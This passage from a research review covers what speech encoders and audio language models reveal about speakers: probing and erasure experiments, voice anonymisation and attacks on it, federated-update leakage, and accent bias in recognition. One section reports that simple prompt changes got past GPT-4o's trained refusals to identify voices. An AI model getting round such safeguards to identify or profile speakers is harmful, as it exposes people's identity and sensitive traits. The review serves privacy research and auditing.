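| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

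BERT clearly uses parts of speech. A probe could also read where phrases start (always guessing the most common answer scores 59%), yet erasing this information did no harm, except that BERT's score fell by slightly under one point when the researchers hid the word it had to predict. The information may also matter in earlier layers. The result for grammatical relations is nearly uninformative, because random erasure did almost as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on the property, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

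Erasure can also remove information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model after erasure and retrained its final step. Word prediction recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied the idea to speech recognition by erasing linearly readable gender at every layer of two models fine-tuned for transcription. The word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2.76% to 2.77% on audiobooks and from 23.96% to 24.18% on TIMIT. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90% on audiobooks and from 19.23% to 21.57% on TIMIT. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight, which fits wav2vec 2.0 better than HuBERT, whose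 errors on audiobooks rose by 40%. They did not compare this with erasing random directions, so HuBERT's extra errors could come from its use of gender or from general damage to the model.

A positive correlation between readability and behaviour is weaker evidence. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) studies translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian, where a phrase like "I was born" may need a masculine or feminine form. The table shows averages over the three languages.

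| Model | Probe macro-F1 for gender | Correct gender, all speakers | Correct gender, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder trained only on speech translation | 0.95 | 85.6% | 78.5% |
| ZeroSwot | 0.61 | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| SeamlessM4T | 0.54 | 53.4% | 14.3% |

Probe scores explained 99% of the variation in gender accuracy across the nine combinations of model and language. This suggests that the models use the speaker's voice when information about gender is available. But there are only three models, which also differ in design and training data, so the correlation can't establish the cause.

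Probe scores also depended on the layer. In ZeroSwot, an adapter connects the speech encoder to a translation model trained on text. A probe scored 0.90 before the adapter and 0.61 after it. The translation model receives only the adapter's output, so an auditor who probed only the encoder would have overestimated the information available to the translation model.

Shifting a representation until a probe changes its answer does not establish use either, since Bourrel and colleagues did this and transcription hardly changed.

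### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that performs at chance shows only that this kind of probe could not read the attribute from this summary of the representation. Linear probes miss nonlinear patterns, as they did with race in BioViL's X-ray representations. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, linear probes fell to near chance after each erasure, but a small nonlinear probe could still detect gender, especially in the early layers. The next layer then made gender linearly readable again, so a failed linear probe does not guarantee that the attribute is unavailable to the rest of the model.

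The attribute may also be concentrated in a few frames. Krishnan and colleagues probed ten evenly spaced points in each recording. In the last four layers of the fine-tuned models, the probes could detect gender at the first and last points but performed close to chance in between. A researcher who probed only the middle would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

Averaging all the frames avoids that mistake but can dilute a local signal. If only two of 500 frames carry the signal, it shrinks to 1/250 of its size in the average. Fucci and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each frame, computing

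o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_L v_L

where v₁ to v_L are transformed versions of the L frames and the weights a₁ to a_L add up to 1. A linear classifier then predicts gender from o.

Padding can also distort an average. Bourrel and colleagues padded short clips to 30 seconds for Whisper and included the padded frames in the average, so five sixths of the frames averaged for a five-second clip would be padding. This could hide an attribute, or create a false signal if one group's clips tend to be shorter.

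A more flexible probe is less likely to miss an attribute the encoder retains, but it can also memorise labels more easily, as Hewitt and Liang found with hidden-layer probes. Researchers can address this by trying both simple and flexible probes and reporting each one's score on a control task.

### Reversing the direction

Probe scores for different attributes are also not on a common scale. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary linear probes on single frames from the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0. At the best layer for each, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over classes. The higher speaker score doesn't show that the model mostly represents speakers, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

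Shen and colleagues' encoding probe works in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting a property from the representation, it predicts the representation from a set of known properties and measures what each one adds. The properties fall into five blocks:

- acoustics, meaning 25 measurements such as pitch, loudness and resonances;
- phonetics, the probability of each speech sound at that instant;
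- the speaker's identity, as one column per person;
- syntax, such as a word's part of speech;
- the word itself, as a vector of 100 numbers.

A regression with all five blocks reconstructs the 768 numbers of each frame. The measure of failure is the unexplained variance,

UV = (squared error of the reconstruction) / (total variation in the representations) = 1 − R²

The researchers then refitted the regression without one block. The contribution of block f is

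UV(all blocks except f) − UV(all blocks)

As a hypothetical example, if UV is 0.40 with all blocks included, 0.42 without speaker identity and 0.55 without phonetics, then speaker identity contributes 0.02 and phonetics 0.15. Because the other blocks stay in, a block's contribution excludes information that they also supply. An earlier method, conditional probing, controls for a correlated property by comparing a normal probe with one that also receives that property, but it does not measure several properties on one scale.

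The data were about 230,000 non-silent frames of audiobook speech from a collection of about 250 speakers. At every layer of the pretrained model, removing acoustics or phonetics hurt the reconstruction more than removing speaker identity did. Fine-tuning for transcription reduced the contribution of speaker identity further and, in the upper layers, increased that of phonetics.

Fine-tuning to identify speakers had the opposite effect. From about layer 7 of 12, removing acoustics or phonetics barely changed how much variation was explained, while removing speaker identity left nearly all of it unexplained. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from these top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the representation. Likewise, speakers could still be identified above chance from the top layers of the transcription model, though speaker identity contributed very little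 there.

A probe can identify an attribute accurately even if that attribute accounts for little of the variation in a representation. In a representation of 768 numbers, one number might always be +1 for Maria and −1 for Ana, while the other 767 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A probe would identify the speaker every time, but the speaker would account for only 1/768 of the variation, or 0.13%.

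Several checks support the main result. Shuffling a block's values instead of deleting it gave nearly the same curves, so having fewer inputs does not explain the gaps. Repeating the analysis of the pretrained model with ten other random samples of frames barely changed the results. The effect of fine-tuning for transcription also appeared in larger models and in HuBERT. However, a second speaker-identification model, fine-tuned on a different collection, gave results much like those of the pretrained model.

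Comparisons between blocks are less reliable, because a block with more numbers can explain more. When the researchers compressed the word vector from 100 numbers to 25, it kept only about 57% of its contribution. Shen and colleagues point out that comparing the same block across models is safer. They also applied the method to grammar. Words contributed more than syntax in BERT and in speech models, but syntax still contributed something that words did not.

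The encoding probe is also observational, so the size of a property's contribution does not prove whether the model uses that property. Another limit for an audit of speaker attributes is that the probe measured identity but not gender or age. If a researcher added a gender column and kept the speaker columns, the measured contribution of gender would be close to zero, because knowing who is speaking already determines the gender label. To measure gender's contribution, the researcher would have to leave identity out, and then the probe would attribute to gender any other differences between the particular men and women in the data.

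### What the labels measure

Even a sound experiment tests only whether a probe can predict the labels. Almost all the gender results use two categories, so they don't show how models represent non-binary speakers. The source of the labels also matters. Fucci and colleagues used speakers' declared pronouns, which avoids guessing gender from the same voice the model will analyse.

Herron and colleagues used two datasets with different age groups, one running from 9–16 to 55–100 and the other from 18–22 to 46–65. A probe trained on the first has to separate people aged 54 and 55 but may treat people aged 55 and 95 as the same. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and neither set of scores measures how precisely a model retains age.

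Accent labels are the least consistent. He and Beigi label speakers by first language, although two native Spanish speakers may have very different accents in English. Herron and colleagues put native speakers of every Asian language in one dialect group. Bourrel and colleagues use five groups, mostly countries, so speakers from Boston and rural Alabama share a label, while an American and a Canadian who sound alike do not. *AccentCL* (2026) merges closely related accents into broader regions because annotators apply the finer labels inconsistently.

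Bad labels can push a score either way. If one self-reported accent in ten is wrong at random, a probe that identified every accent perfectly would score only about 90%. If the label follows nationality and each country's recordings have their own sound, the score will be too high. A label may also have nothing to do with the voice. The study of spoken commands first used an arbitrary grouping of speaker ID codes as its "sensitive attribute". The researchers attributed their null result to that choice and switched to ten groups of speakers whose voices had similar spectra.

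### What an audit should report

Before it says that a model "encodes" an attribute, an audit should report:

- the score next to the chance level and class sizes, with the layer and the number of layers tried;
- how many speakers each class has, and whether any speaker, or an altered copy of a training clip, appears in the test set;
- the same probe's score on random labels that a probe could learn only by memorising;
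- the score on another collection, or with microphone, site, age and sex held constant;
- the type of probe and how it combined the frames, with at least one nonlinear probe before any claim that the attribute is absent;
- who assigned the labels, what they stand in for and whom they leave out;
- for any claim that the model uses the attribute, how its output changes when the attribute is erased, next to the effect of erasing as many random directions.

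## What could someone else recover about a speaker?

A probe score measures what a researcher can read from an encoder they control. Other people usually have less access. They may have only a recording, use an assistant that answers questions about recordings, or run a server that receives model updates from people's phones. What they can learn about a speaker depends on their access and on how much of that person's speech they already have.

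### One recording

Anyone with a recording can run it through a public speaker-recognition model and train small classifiers to predict the speaker's attributes from the model's output. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tested whether a list of attributes obtained this way could single a person out. They used 72 celebrities from VoxCeleb2, a collection of YouTube speech. Each celebrity's profile consisted of gender, one of three age groups, one of 29 accents (in practice, nationalities) and one of six professions, which gives 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 possible profiles.

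Privacy researchers measure this risk by k, the size of the anonymity set, which is the group of people who share a profile. If a woman has the same profile as three other people in the data, k is 4 for all of them. If k is 1, she is unique, and anyone who learns her profile can identify her. Rahman and colleagues treat 5 as the smallest acceptable k. Based on their true attributes, 38.9% of the celebrities (28 people) were unique, and 65.3% had a k below 5.

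These percentages would be much lower in a larger group. At most 1,044 people can be unique in a group of any size, which is about 0.1% of a city of a million. Rahman and colleagues defend the small sample by pointing to earlier research in which personal records isolated individuals in very large datasets. But records such as credit-card purchases allow far more combinations than four broad attributes do. The threat is greatest when the other party already knows that the speaker belongs to a small group, such as the staff of one office.

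An attacker also has to infer the attributes. From a single clip, the classifiers got gender right 99% of the time, accent 64%, profession 53% and age 76%. Guessing in proportion to group size would score 55%, 39%, 42% and 71%. The 71% for age implies that about four in five clips come from one age group, so always naming that group would do at least as well as the classifier.

These mistakes protected people only partly. When the researchers inferred profiles from all of a speaker's clips, 341 on average, the share of unique people fell from 38.9% to 31.9%, but the share with a k below 10 rose from 72.2% to 80.6%. For example, if twelve American actors share a profile and the classifier mistakes one of them for a Canadian, few others share his new profile, and the group he left is smaller.

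A unique but wrong profile can identify a speaker only if the other party has the same wrong profile from another source, which can happen because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same voice. Rahman and colleagues tested this with an attacker who holds many labelled clips of all 72 celebrities and one unlabelled clip of each. The attacker infers a profile for each clip and names the celebrity whose profile matches exactly, choosing at random if there are several. This identified 33% of the speakers, against 1.4% for guessing. Using the celebrities' true profiles instead of inferred ones identified 28%, so consistent mistakes helped slightly.

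### The same recording, anonymised

Anonymisation software alters a recording so that the words survive and the voice does not. Rahman and colleagues tested four systems that serve as baselines in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, the main competition in this field:

- McAdams shifts the resonances of the voice with a signal-processing formula;
- STTTS transcribes the speech and resynthesises it in another voice;
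- NAC regenerates the speech in another voice with a neural audio codec;
- ASRBN keeps the pitch and a compressed version of a speech recogniser's representation, and builds a new voice around them.

The table shows how often the classifiers were right about a single clip.

| Attribute | Unaltered | McAdams | STTTS | NAC | ASRBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99% | 80% | 47% | 67% | 53% |
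| Age | 76% | 56% | 31% | 65% | 36% |
| Accent | 64% | 52% | 38% | 38% | 49% |
| Profession | 53% | 57% | 26% | 38% | 39% |

Accuracy fell on nearly everything, but the attacker could still identify 18% to 29% of the speakers, depending on the system, by comparing profiles inferred from anonymised clips with profiles inferred from ordinary ones.

In the same experiment, the attacker also compared anonymised clips with the celebrities' true profiles. The reported success rate was 42% for ASRBN, higher than the 28% for unaltered speech. The 42% figure is hard to accept because an exact match requires all four inferred attributes to be correct, and age alone was correct for only 36% of ASRBN clips. The figure may leave out speakers whose inferred profile matched nobody. It is therefore poor evidence that anonymising a voice can make its owner easier to identify.

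### How the VoicePrivacy Challenge scores anonymisers

The challenge's goal is narrower than hiding everything about the speaker. In the third edition, held in 2024, participants had to conceal the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotional state, so an entry that hid emotion would lose points (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026, *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*).

*Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the evaluation as a game between a user, who shares anonymised recordings, and an attacker, who tries to tell whether two recordings come from the same person. The attacker anonymises a large set of audiobook recordings with the same system and trains a speaker-recognition model on them. The model turns each recording into a vector, and the attacker declares a match if two vectors are similar enough. The privacy score is the attacker's equal error rate, so 50%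 means the attacker can only guess. Two other models measure how much of the words and emotion remains after anonymisation.

The privacy score depends heavily on the attacker. An "ignorant" attacker compares ordinary recordings with anonymised ones. A "lazy-informed" attacker also anonymises the reference recordings but uses a model trained on ordinary speech, while a "semi-informed" attacker trains on anonymised speech too. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* strengthens the attacker again by first training it on a large amount of voice-converted speech. It also adds cross-gender pairs of recordings and a track in French, Spanish, English and German. *LiveAnon* (2026) points out that privacy scores from the two editions are therefore not directly comparable.

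An anonymiser also looks more private than it is when it is tested against an attacker that relies on the wrong features of a voice. Most systems replace the timbre, the feature standard speaker-recognition models rely on. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, compared such a model with one designed to capture rhythm, accent and speaking style. For NAC, the equal error rate was 49.5% with the timbre model, which is almost perfect privacy, and 32.0% with the other model. For one of the 2024 entries, the rates were 35.9% and 22.1%, respectively.

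The equal error rate can hide a further risk, because it describes an attacker who accepts many false matches. *VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many true matches an attacker finds when only 0.1% of pairs from different people are accepted as matches. The study applied ASRBN to real speech and gave the attacker 30 reference clips of each target. The equal error rate was 36.3% when the attacker averaged the clips and 35.1% when the attacker used only the most similar one. At the 0.1% false-match rate, averaging found 1.15% of the true matches, while using the most similar clip found 19.3%.

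The practical difference is easiest to see in the odds:

odds after a match = odds before × (true match rate / false match rate)

Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be any one of 100 people, so the odds that it is a given person are 1 to 99 before the test. For the averaging attacker, a match multiplies those odds by 1.15 / 0.1 = 11.5, which gives about a 10% chance of being right. For the other attacker, a match multiplies them by 193, which gives about a 66% chance.

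With 200 reference clips, the stronger attacker found 58.7% of true matches at the same threshold. At a threshold with a tenth of the false match rate, it found 52.8%, though that threshold would rest on about five false matches in 50,000 pairs. Few people have 200 recordings available to a stranger, but podcasters and politicians do, and a call centre may have that many from a regular customer. Average scores are a poor guide to the risk for these people.

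### Do accent and gender survive?

Three groups of researchers tested the anonymiser ASRBN and reached conflicting conclusions about whether it removes gender and accent. Rahman and colleagues' classifiers identified gender barely better than chance. Bakari and colleagues tested accent on 130 speakers, ten for each of 13 English accents. Their classifier recognised 56.8% of the accents in the original recordings and 7.7% after ASRBN, the rate expected from guessing. However, Tsaprazlis and colleagues report that gender and accent remained almost perfectly separable.

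The most likely reason is that the first two groups used classifiers trained on ordinary speech, whereas Tsaprazlis and colleagues trained theirs on anonymised speech. Anonymisation can change where the evidence of an attribute appears, so that a classifier trained only on ordinary speech misses it. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also did no better than chance when they compared the similarity of attribute vectors without training on anonymised speech.

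Their result still needs caution because they give no accuracy figures for it, and their three accent groups (North American, British and South Asian) are much broader than Bakari and colleagues' 13. They also chose the replacement voices by attribute. If a woman's clip usually received another woman's voice, a classifier could get her gender right from the new voice alone. The experiment shows that a low score from an unadapted classifier is weak evidence of protection, but it is a less reliable measure of exactly how much ASRBN leaks.

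Protection also varied between accents. After NAC, the classifier still recognised 62% of English speakers, down from 78%, but only 21% of South Asian speakers, down from 88%. A higher rate does not always mean that a group is more exposed. After STTTS, the classifier recognised 67% of Canadian speakers, but Bakari and colleagues trace this to training data that pulls every accent towards North American ones. A classifier that labels most speakers Canadian will label Canadians correctly even if it has learned nothing about them.

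Newer systems target one attribute directly. In *Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech*, Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2025) trained a network to move a recording's pitch and resonances towards values typical of men and women combined. The table shows a sex classifier's equal error rate on 40 speakers (50% is ideal) and a speech recogniser's word error rate.

| System | Unadapted classifier | Classifier adapted to the system | Word error rate |
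|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 7.2% | | 1.8% |
| Earlier system for hiding sex | 36.9% | 16.4% | 2.5% |
| Codec-based anonymiser | 48.6% | 32.2% | 5.9% |
| Qu and colleagues' system | 55.4% | 47.3% | 2.5% |

The new system learned to confuse the unadapted classifier during training, so the 55.4% against that classifier was almost guaranteed. The 47.3% against an adapted classifier is better evidence, and the other systems did much worse once the classifier had adapted. But the 47.3% comes from 40 people reading audiobooks in good conditions, and no one tested whether word choice or intonation in ordinary conversation would still identify the speaker.

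Hiding an accent reduces speech recognition accuracy more. *PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) replaces Indian-accented pronunciation with American pronunciation while a person is speaking, with a delay of about a quarter of a second. An accent classifier labelled 86.5% of the original clips as non-native and 3.0% of the converted ones, but Whisper's word error rate rose from 11% to 24%. The underlying synthesiser alone, without accent conversion, removed much of the accent and the accuracy, reducing the share of clips labelled non-native to 42.5% and raising the word error rate to 35%.

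PHONOS has so far been tested on only four Indian-English speakers, and against a classifier that had not adapted to it. Given what happened with ASRBN, the 3.0% should not count as a privacy guarantee. Quamer and colleagues also caution that they did not test an attacker.

### An assistant that answers questions

Asking an audio language model about a speaker requires no labelled data and none of the skill needed to train a classifier. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on eight attributes, using 22,064 clips. Most clips came from public lectures, with labels from the speakers' official biographies. The researchers told the models to judge only the sound of the voice. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with the label, and counted refusals as wrong.

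The table compares the scores with random guessing among the categories that appear in the researchers' examples. The open models are the nine the researchers list as open-source.

| Attribute | Categories | Guessing | Open models, average | Best of all 13 | Refusals by GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 63% |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 54% |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% | 26% |
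| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% | 65% |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% | 94% |
| Social class | 3 | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% | 49% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% | 100% |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 20% |

Most models inferred only gender reliably. Accuracy was clearly above guessing for accent and slightly above it for age. The average open model did no better than guessing on weight, and worse than guessing on education, income, social class and health. Even the best model did no better than guessing on health, for which the clips were coughs, laughs and sighs instead of speech.

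The high individual scores on education and income are the most alarming results in the benchmark and also the least reliable. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 61.2% on income, where guessing would score 33%. MERaLION, a weaker model, came second with 51.7%. When Wang and colleagues gave the models empty audio, they found that MERaLION's answers followed nearly the same distribution as when it was given a voice, particularly on attributes such as income. If a model can score 51.7% without using the voice, then 51.7% is a fairer baseline than 33%, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash beats it by less than ten points.

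The automatic judge may also have been too lenient. The researchers list "50 to 60 years old" as a successful inference for both a "senior adult" and an "elderly" speaker. On the other hand, the scores understate how accurate some models are when they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 46% of the income questions and got 34.6% of all of them right, so about 64% of the answers it gave were correct.

In lecture recordings, the models could have inferred a speaker's attributes from the words. When Wang and colleagues gave the models only transcripts, the best scores were worse than guessing on most attributes. The words are therefore an unlikely source, but differences in recording conditions, such as between a school event and a university lecture hall, could still have helped the models.

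Asking a model to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. Wang and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 22.1 points on accent and 10.8 on income, and conclude that more capable models will be greater threats to privacy. They also report that it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on weight by 23.5 points. These figures are difficult to use because Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 19.1% on weight in the main comparison, so the two experiments must have started from different baselines.

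Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, combined an audio model with a text model, which has more general knowledge. The text model sends follow-up questions to the audio model and evaluates the answers. This improved on audio models alone by 9.8 to 40.7 percentage points across 12 attributes, including occupation, habits and marital status. Some of the test data comes from television dramas, where characters' voices and surroundings may fit their roles better than real people's do.

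The other sounds in a recording can matter as much as the voice. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists unintended attribute inference as a core risk and cites work on locating users by combining background noise with clues in what they say. Anonymising the voice would not remove the background noise or the spoken clues.

### Refusing to guess

Developers can train a model to decline these questions. In the benchmark, GPT-4o-Audio refused most often. It refused every question about weight but answered 80% of those about health. The open models refused less than 1% of questions about gender, age and accent. Only 12% of GPT-4o-Audio's gender answers that did not count as refusals were correct, far below chance, so some of them were probably evasive.

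A written instruction to respect the user's privacy raised the average refusal rate across six models from 28% to nearly 100% for income and from 7% to 55% for social class, but the rate for gender stayed at 0.9%. The instruction works only if the company running the service adds it. Someone who downloads an open model can leave it out and also train the refusals away.

OpenAI prohibits GPT-4o from identifying people by voice or inferring sensitive traits, and trained it to refuse. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that simple changes to the prompt bypassed these refusals in most cases. They then played the model clips of 12 public figures, recorded after its training cutoff, and discarded any it could attribute from the transcript alone.

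GPT-4o named Donald Trump in every clip it answered and Kamala Harris in 72%, but the poet Ocean Vuong in only 12%. It refused 1.5% to 16% of requests, depending on the person. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4% to 54% and almost never refused. Qwen2-Audio scored zero for eight of the 12 people, which He et al. attribute to a lack of ability rather than caution.

He and colleagues argue that the capability extends beyond public figures and would be more serious for private individuals. The experiment supports this only in part. A model can name a celebrity because its training data probably contained both the voice and the name, but for most people it contained neither. Someone who already holds a labelled recording of a private person can identify them, but an ordinary speaker-recognition model would do this better.

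The researchers also asked the models to recognise emotions in a simulated law office, under instructions not to do so. They used 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice. GPT-4o refused 43% of the requests and got 63% of the rest right. Gemini and Qwen2-Audio never refused and scored 60% and 76%. Always answering "happy" would score about 50%, and Gemini seems to have favoured that answer, since it got 93% of the happy clips right but only 28% of the angry ones. When GPT-4o and Gemini saw only a transcript, they refused every time, so they followed the instruction consistently only for text.

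These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about newer releases. The underlying problem is more durable, because a model that refuses to state an attribute can still let it influence other answers. In another test, synthetic male and female voices spoke the same sentence about being a great construction worker. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female voices, though nobody had asked about gender.

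### Giving the model less to hear

He and colleagues propose applying the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. For example, a PDF reader has no reason to use the microphone. Similarly, a language model that sets timers and sends messages needs only the words of a request, not the voice, so a cascade with a separate speech recogniser is enough. A pronunciation tutor needs to hear sounds and intonation, but perhaps not everything that could identify the speaker.

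The main argument for this approach is that no prompt can extract a voice the language model never received. Cascades also already exist, and Billa's comparison suggests that they lose very little on some tasks.

Running a speech recogniser first and passing on only the transcript usually adds delay, and it discards the tone that distinguishes a sarcastic remark from a sincere one. The transcript still reveals something about the speaker, and whoever operates the system can still probe the recogniser's own representations of the voice.

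For products that need more than the words, He and colleagues suggest anonymising voices in the training data or passing on only the parts of the audio code that represent meaning, though they present both as open research problems. The experiments on codecs and anonymisers suggest that cleanly separating meaning from personal attributes will be difficult, since a speaker's sex can still be recovered after heavy compression, and accent could still be recovered after processing by several anonymisers built to change the voice.

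### Updates from a phone

Federated learning also limits what leaves a device. The phone downloads a shared model, trains it on its owner's speech, and sends back the changed weights. A server combines the weights from many phones into a new shared model and never receives the recordings. The changes to the weights still depend on the owner's speech, although developers describe the method as privacy-preserving.

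Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, tested what a server that follows the rules could infer from a single person's update. They imitated phones with copies of a model, each trained on a single public recording of a person whose attributes were known. They reduced each copy to a coarse summary, which was 1,916 numbers for a Whisper model with 244 million weights. They assigned each new person to the group whose average summary was closest to that person's.

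All the tasks had two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Task | People | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native or non-native accent | 200 | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 men | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Dysarthria or not | 15 | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 24 actors | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 24 actors | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 24 actors | 46% | 48% | 73% |
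| Male or female | 200 | 64% | 63% | 46% |

The order of difficulty is almost the reverse of what probes find. Gender is the easiest attribute to read from a speech encoder's representations, but here it was the hardest to infer. The gender test set had only 50 people, so even the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points and is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Al-Ali and colleagues' explanation is that an update reflects what the model still had to learn, because training changes the weights most when the model makes large errors. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had learned from audiobooks read by native English speakers of both sexes, so women's voices were familiar to them but strong Korean accents were not. If so, the accents a model handles worst would leave the clearest traces in its updates.

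In a test with wav2vec 2.0 and ten accents, an attack recognised each accent at least 90% of the time, with 20 test speakers per accent. After the shared model was trained on 137 recordings of other speakers with these accents, accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent, compared with about 10% from guessing. This small, varied set of recordings removed most of the leak, and would presumably improve transcription for the same speakers.

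The remedy covers only the accents that the developer included. For five others, including Japanese and Polish, the attack still classified 79% to 100% of speakers correctly, with 14 test speakers per accent. People with uncommon accents are the least likely to appear in the developer's recordings, so the protection would be weakest for them.

Lack of familiarity does not fully explain the leakage, since Whisper leaked accent more than HuBERT (93% against 80%) despite having learned from much more varied speech. The extra training may also have worked partly by teaching the model the passage, because everyone in this archive reads the same text. The continued success on the five other accents counts against this, if Al-Ali and colleagues tested those accents on the retrained model, as their discussion implies.

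The near-perfect results for age are the most surprising, because probes recover adult age poorly even from complete representations. The wide gap between the two age groups made the task easier, but each group had only 35 men. A difference in recording conditions between younger and older speakers could produce the same result, and the experiment did not rule this out. The dysarthria scores may have the same problem, since they come from the TORGO collection.

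The setting also favours the attacker because each update came from a single recording and the server could inspect it separately. Many federated systems can add up the updates of many phones under encryption, so that the server sees only the total. This would block the attack in the form that Al-Ali and colleagues tested. Sending only part of the model would be a weaker defence, because the researchers could infer age from the weights of any single layer of wav2vec 2.0 almost as well as from all of them.

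## Does retained information lead to unequal treatment?

A person's voice can put them at a disadvantage even if nobody tries to learn anything from it. A speech recogniser may get more of their words wrong, which is worse service. Or a system may recognise every word correctly and still give a different answer because of how they sound, which is different treatment.

A model can treat people differently because of their voice only if information about the voice reaches its output. It can still serve some speakers worse without that information, because a recogniser may fail on pronunciations that were rare in its training data. Some of the damage happens before the sound reaches an encoder. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites telephone codecs that degrade women's speech more than men's.

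### More errors for some speakers

In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke at Stanford University tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. At least half the words were wrong in over 20% of the transcripts of clips from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% for white speakers, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. The gap was as large when speakers of both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke's team attributed it to the part of each system that models sound rather than the part that predicts likely words.

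Such errors do harm beyond the time lost correcting them. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures made African American users feel "othered". The survey of more than 400 studies also covers automatically scored job interviews, where commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately, and medical dictation, where errors are more common for accented speech and can include wrong drug names and doses.

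Larger models have not reliably closed the gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

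The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of them, it widened again in the most recent releases to 9.2 points, its average for the whole period. In the other, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points. Developers may not notice these gaps, because only 12 of the 61 tests in their technical reports took accent into account.

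These gaps are larger than those a typical speaker with a minority accent would experience, because Metzger and colleagues always chose the worst-served accent. Their most dramatic figure is a 65-percentage-point rise in errors between one system and the next, on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. But the earlier system was a version of OpenAI's Whisper and the later one was Meta's MMS, which Meta built to cover many more languages, so the rise does not mean that either company's product got worse.

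Specific features of speech explain part of the gap. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. They looked at two regular features of the dialect: shortening a final pair of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy".

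Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance more than shortening the consonants did. Shortened consonants mainly caused errors in the word that contained them. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up without compounding, although the researchers could not rule out a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. A model could make all these errors without representing the speaker's race.

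### Where in the encoder the gap opens

Companies sell complete systems, so tests of their products cannot show which part causes unequal treatment. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder layer by layer. They froze Whisper's encoder and seven models trained on untranscribed audio, including versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. On each layer, they trained one linear layer to transcribe speech and another to identify the speaker. They used the Sonos and Fair-speech collections, in which the same research group had earlier looked for speaker attributes.

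For each group g, they subtracted the overall error rate from the group's own:

relative error of g = E_g − E

A group's relative error is its error rate minus the overall error rate. The bias for an attribute, such as native-speaker status, is the average absolute relative error across its groups. Suppose a layer gets 17% of words wrong for native speakers, 29% for non-native speakers and 20% overall. The relative errors are −3 and +9 points, so the bias is 6 points.

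Transcription was less accurate for some groups from the first layers, mainly non-native speakers and children. These gaps grew from layer to layer as transcription improved, and the layers that transcribed best had close to the largest gaps. In speaker identification, by contrast, the early layers were the most accurate and worked almost equally well for all groups. Gaps for women and children opened only as accuracy declined in later layers.

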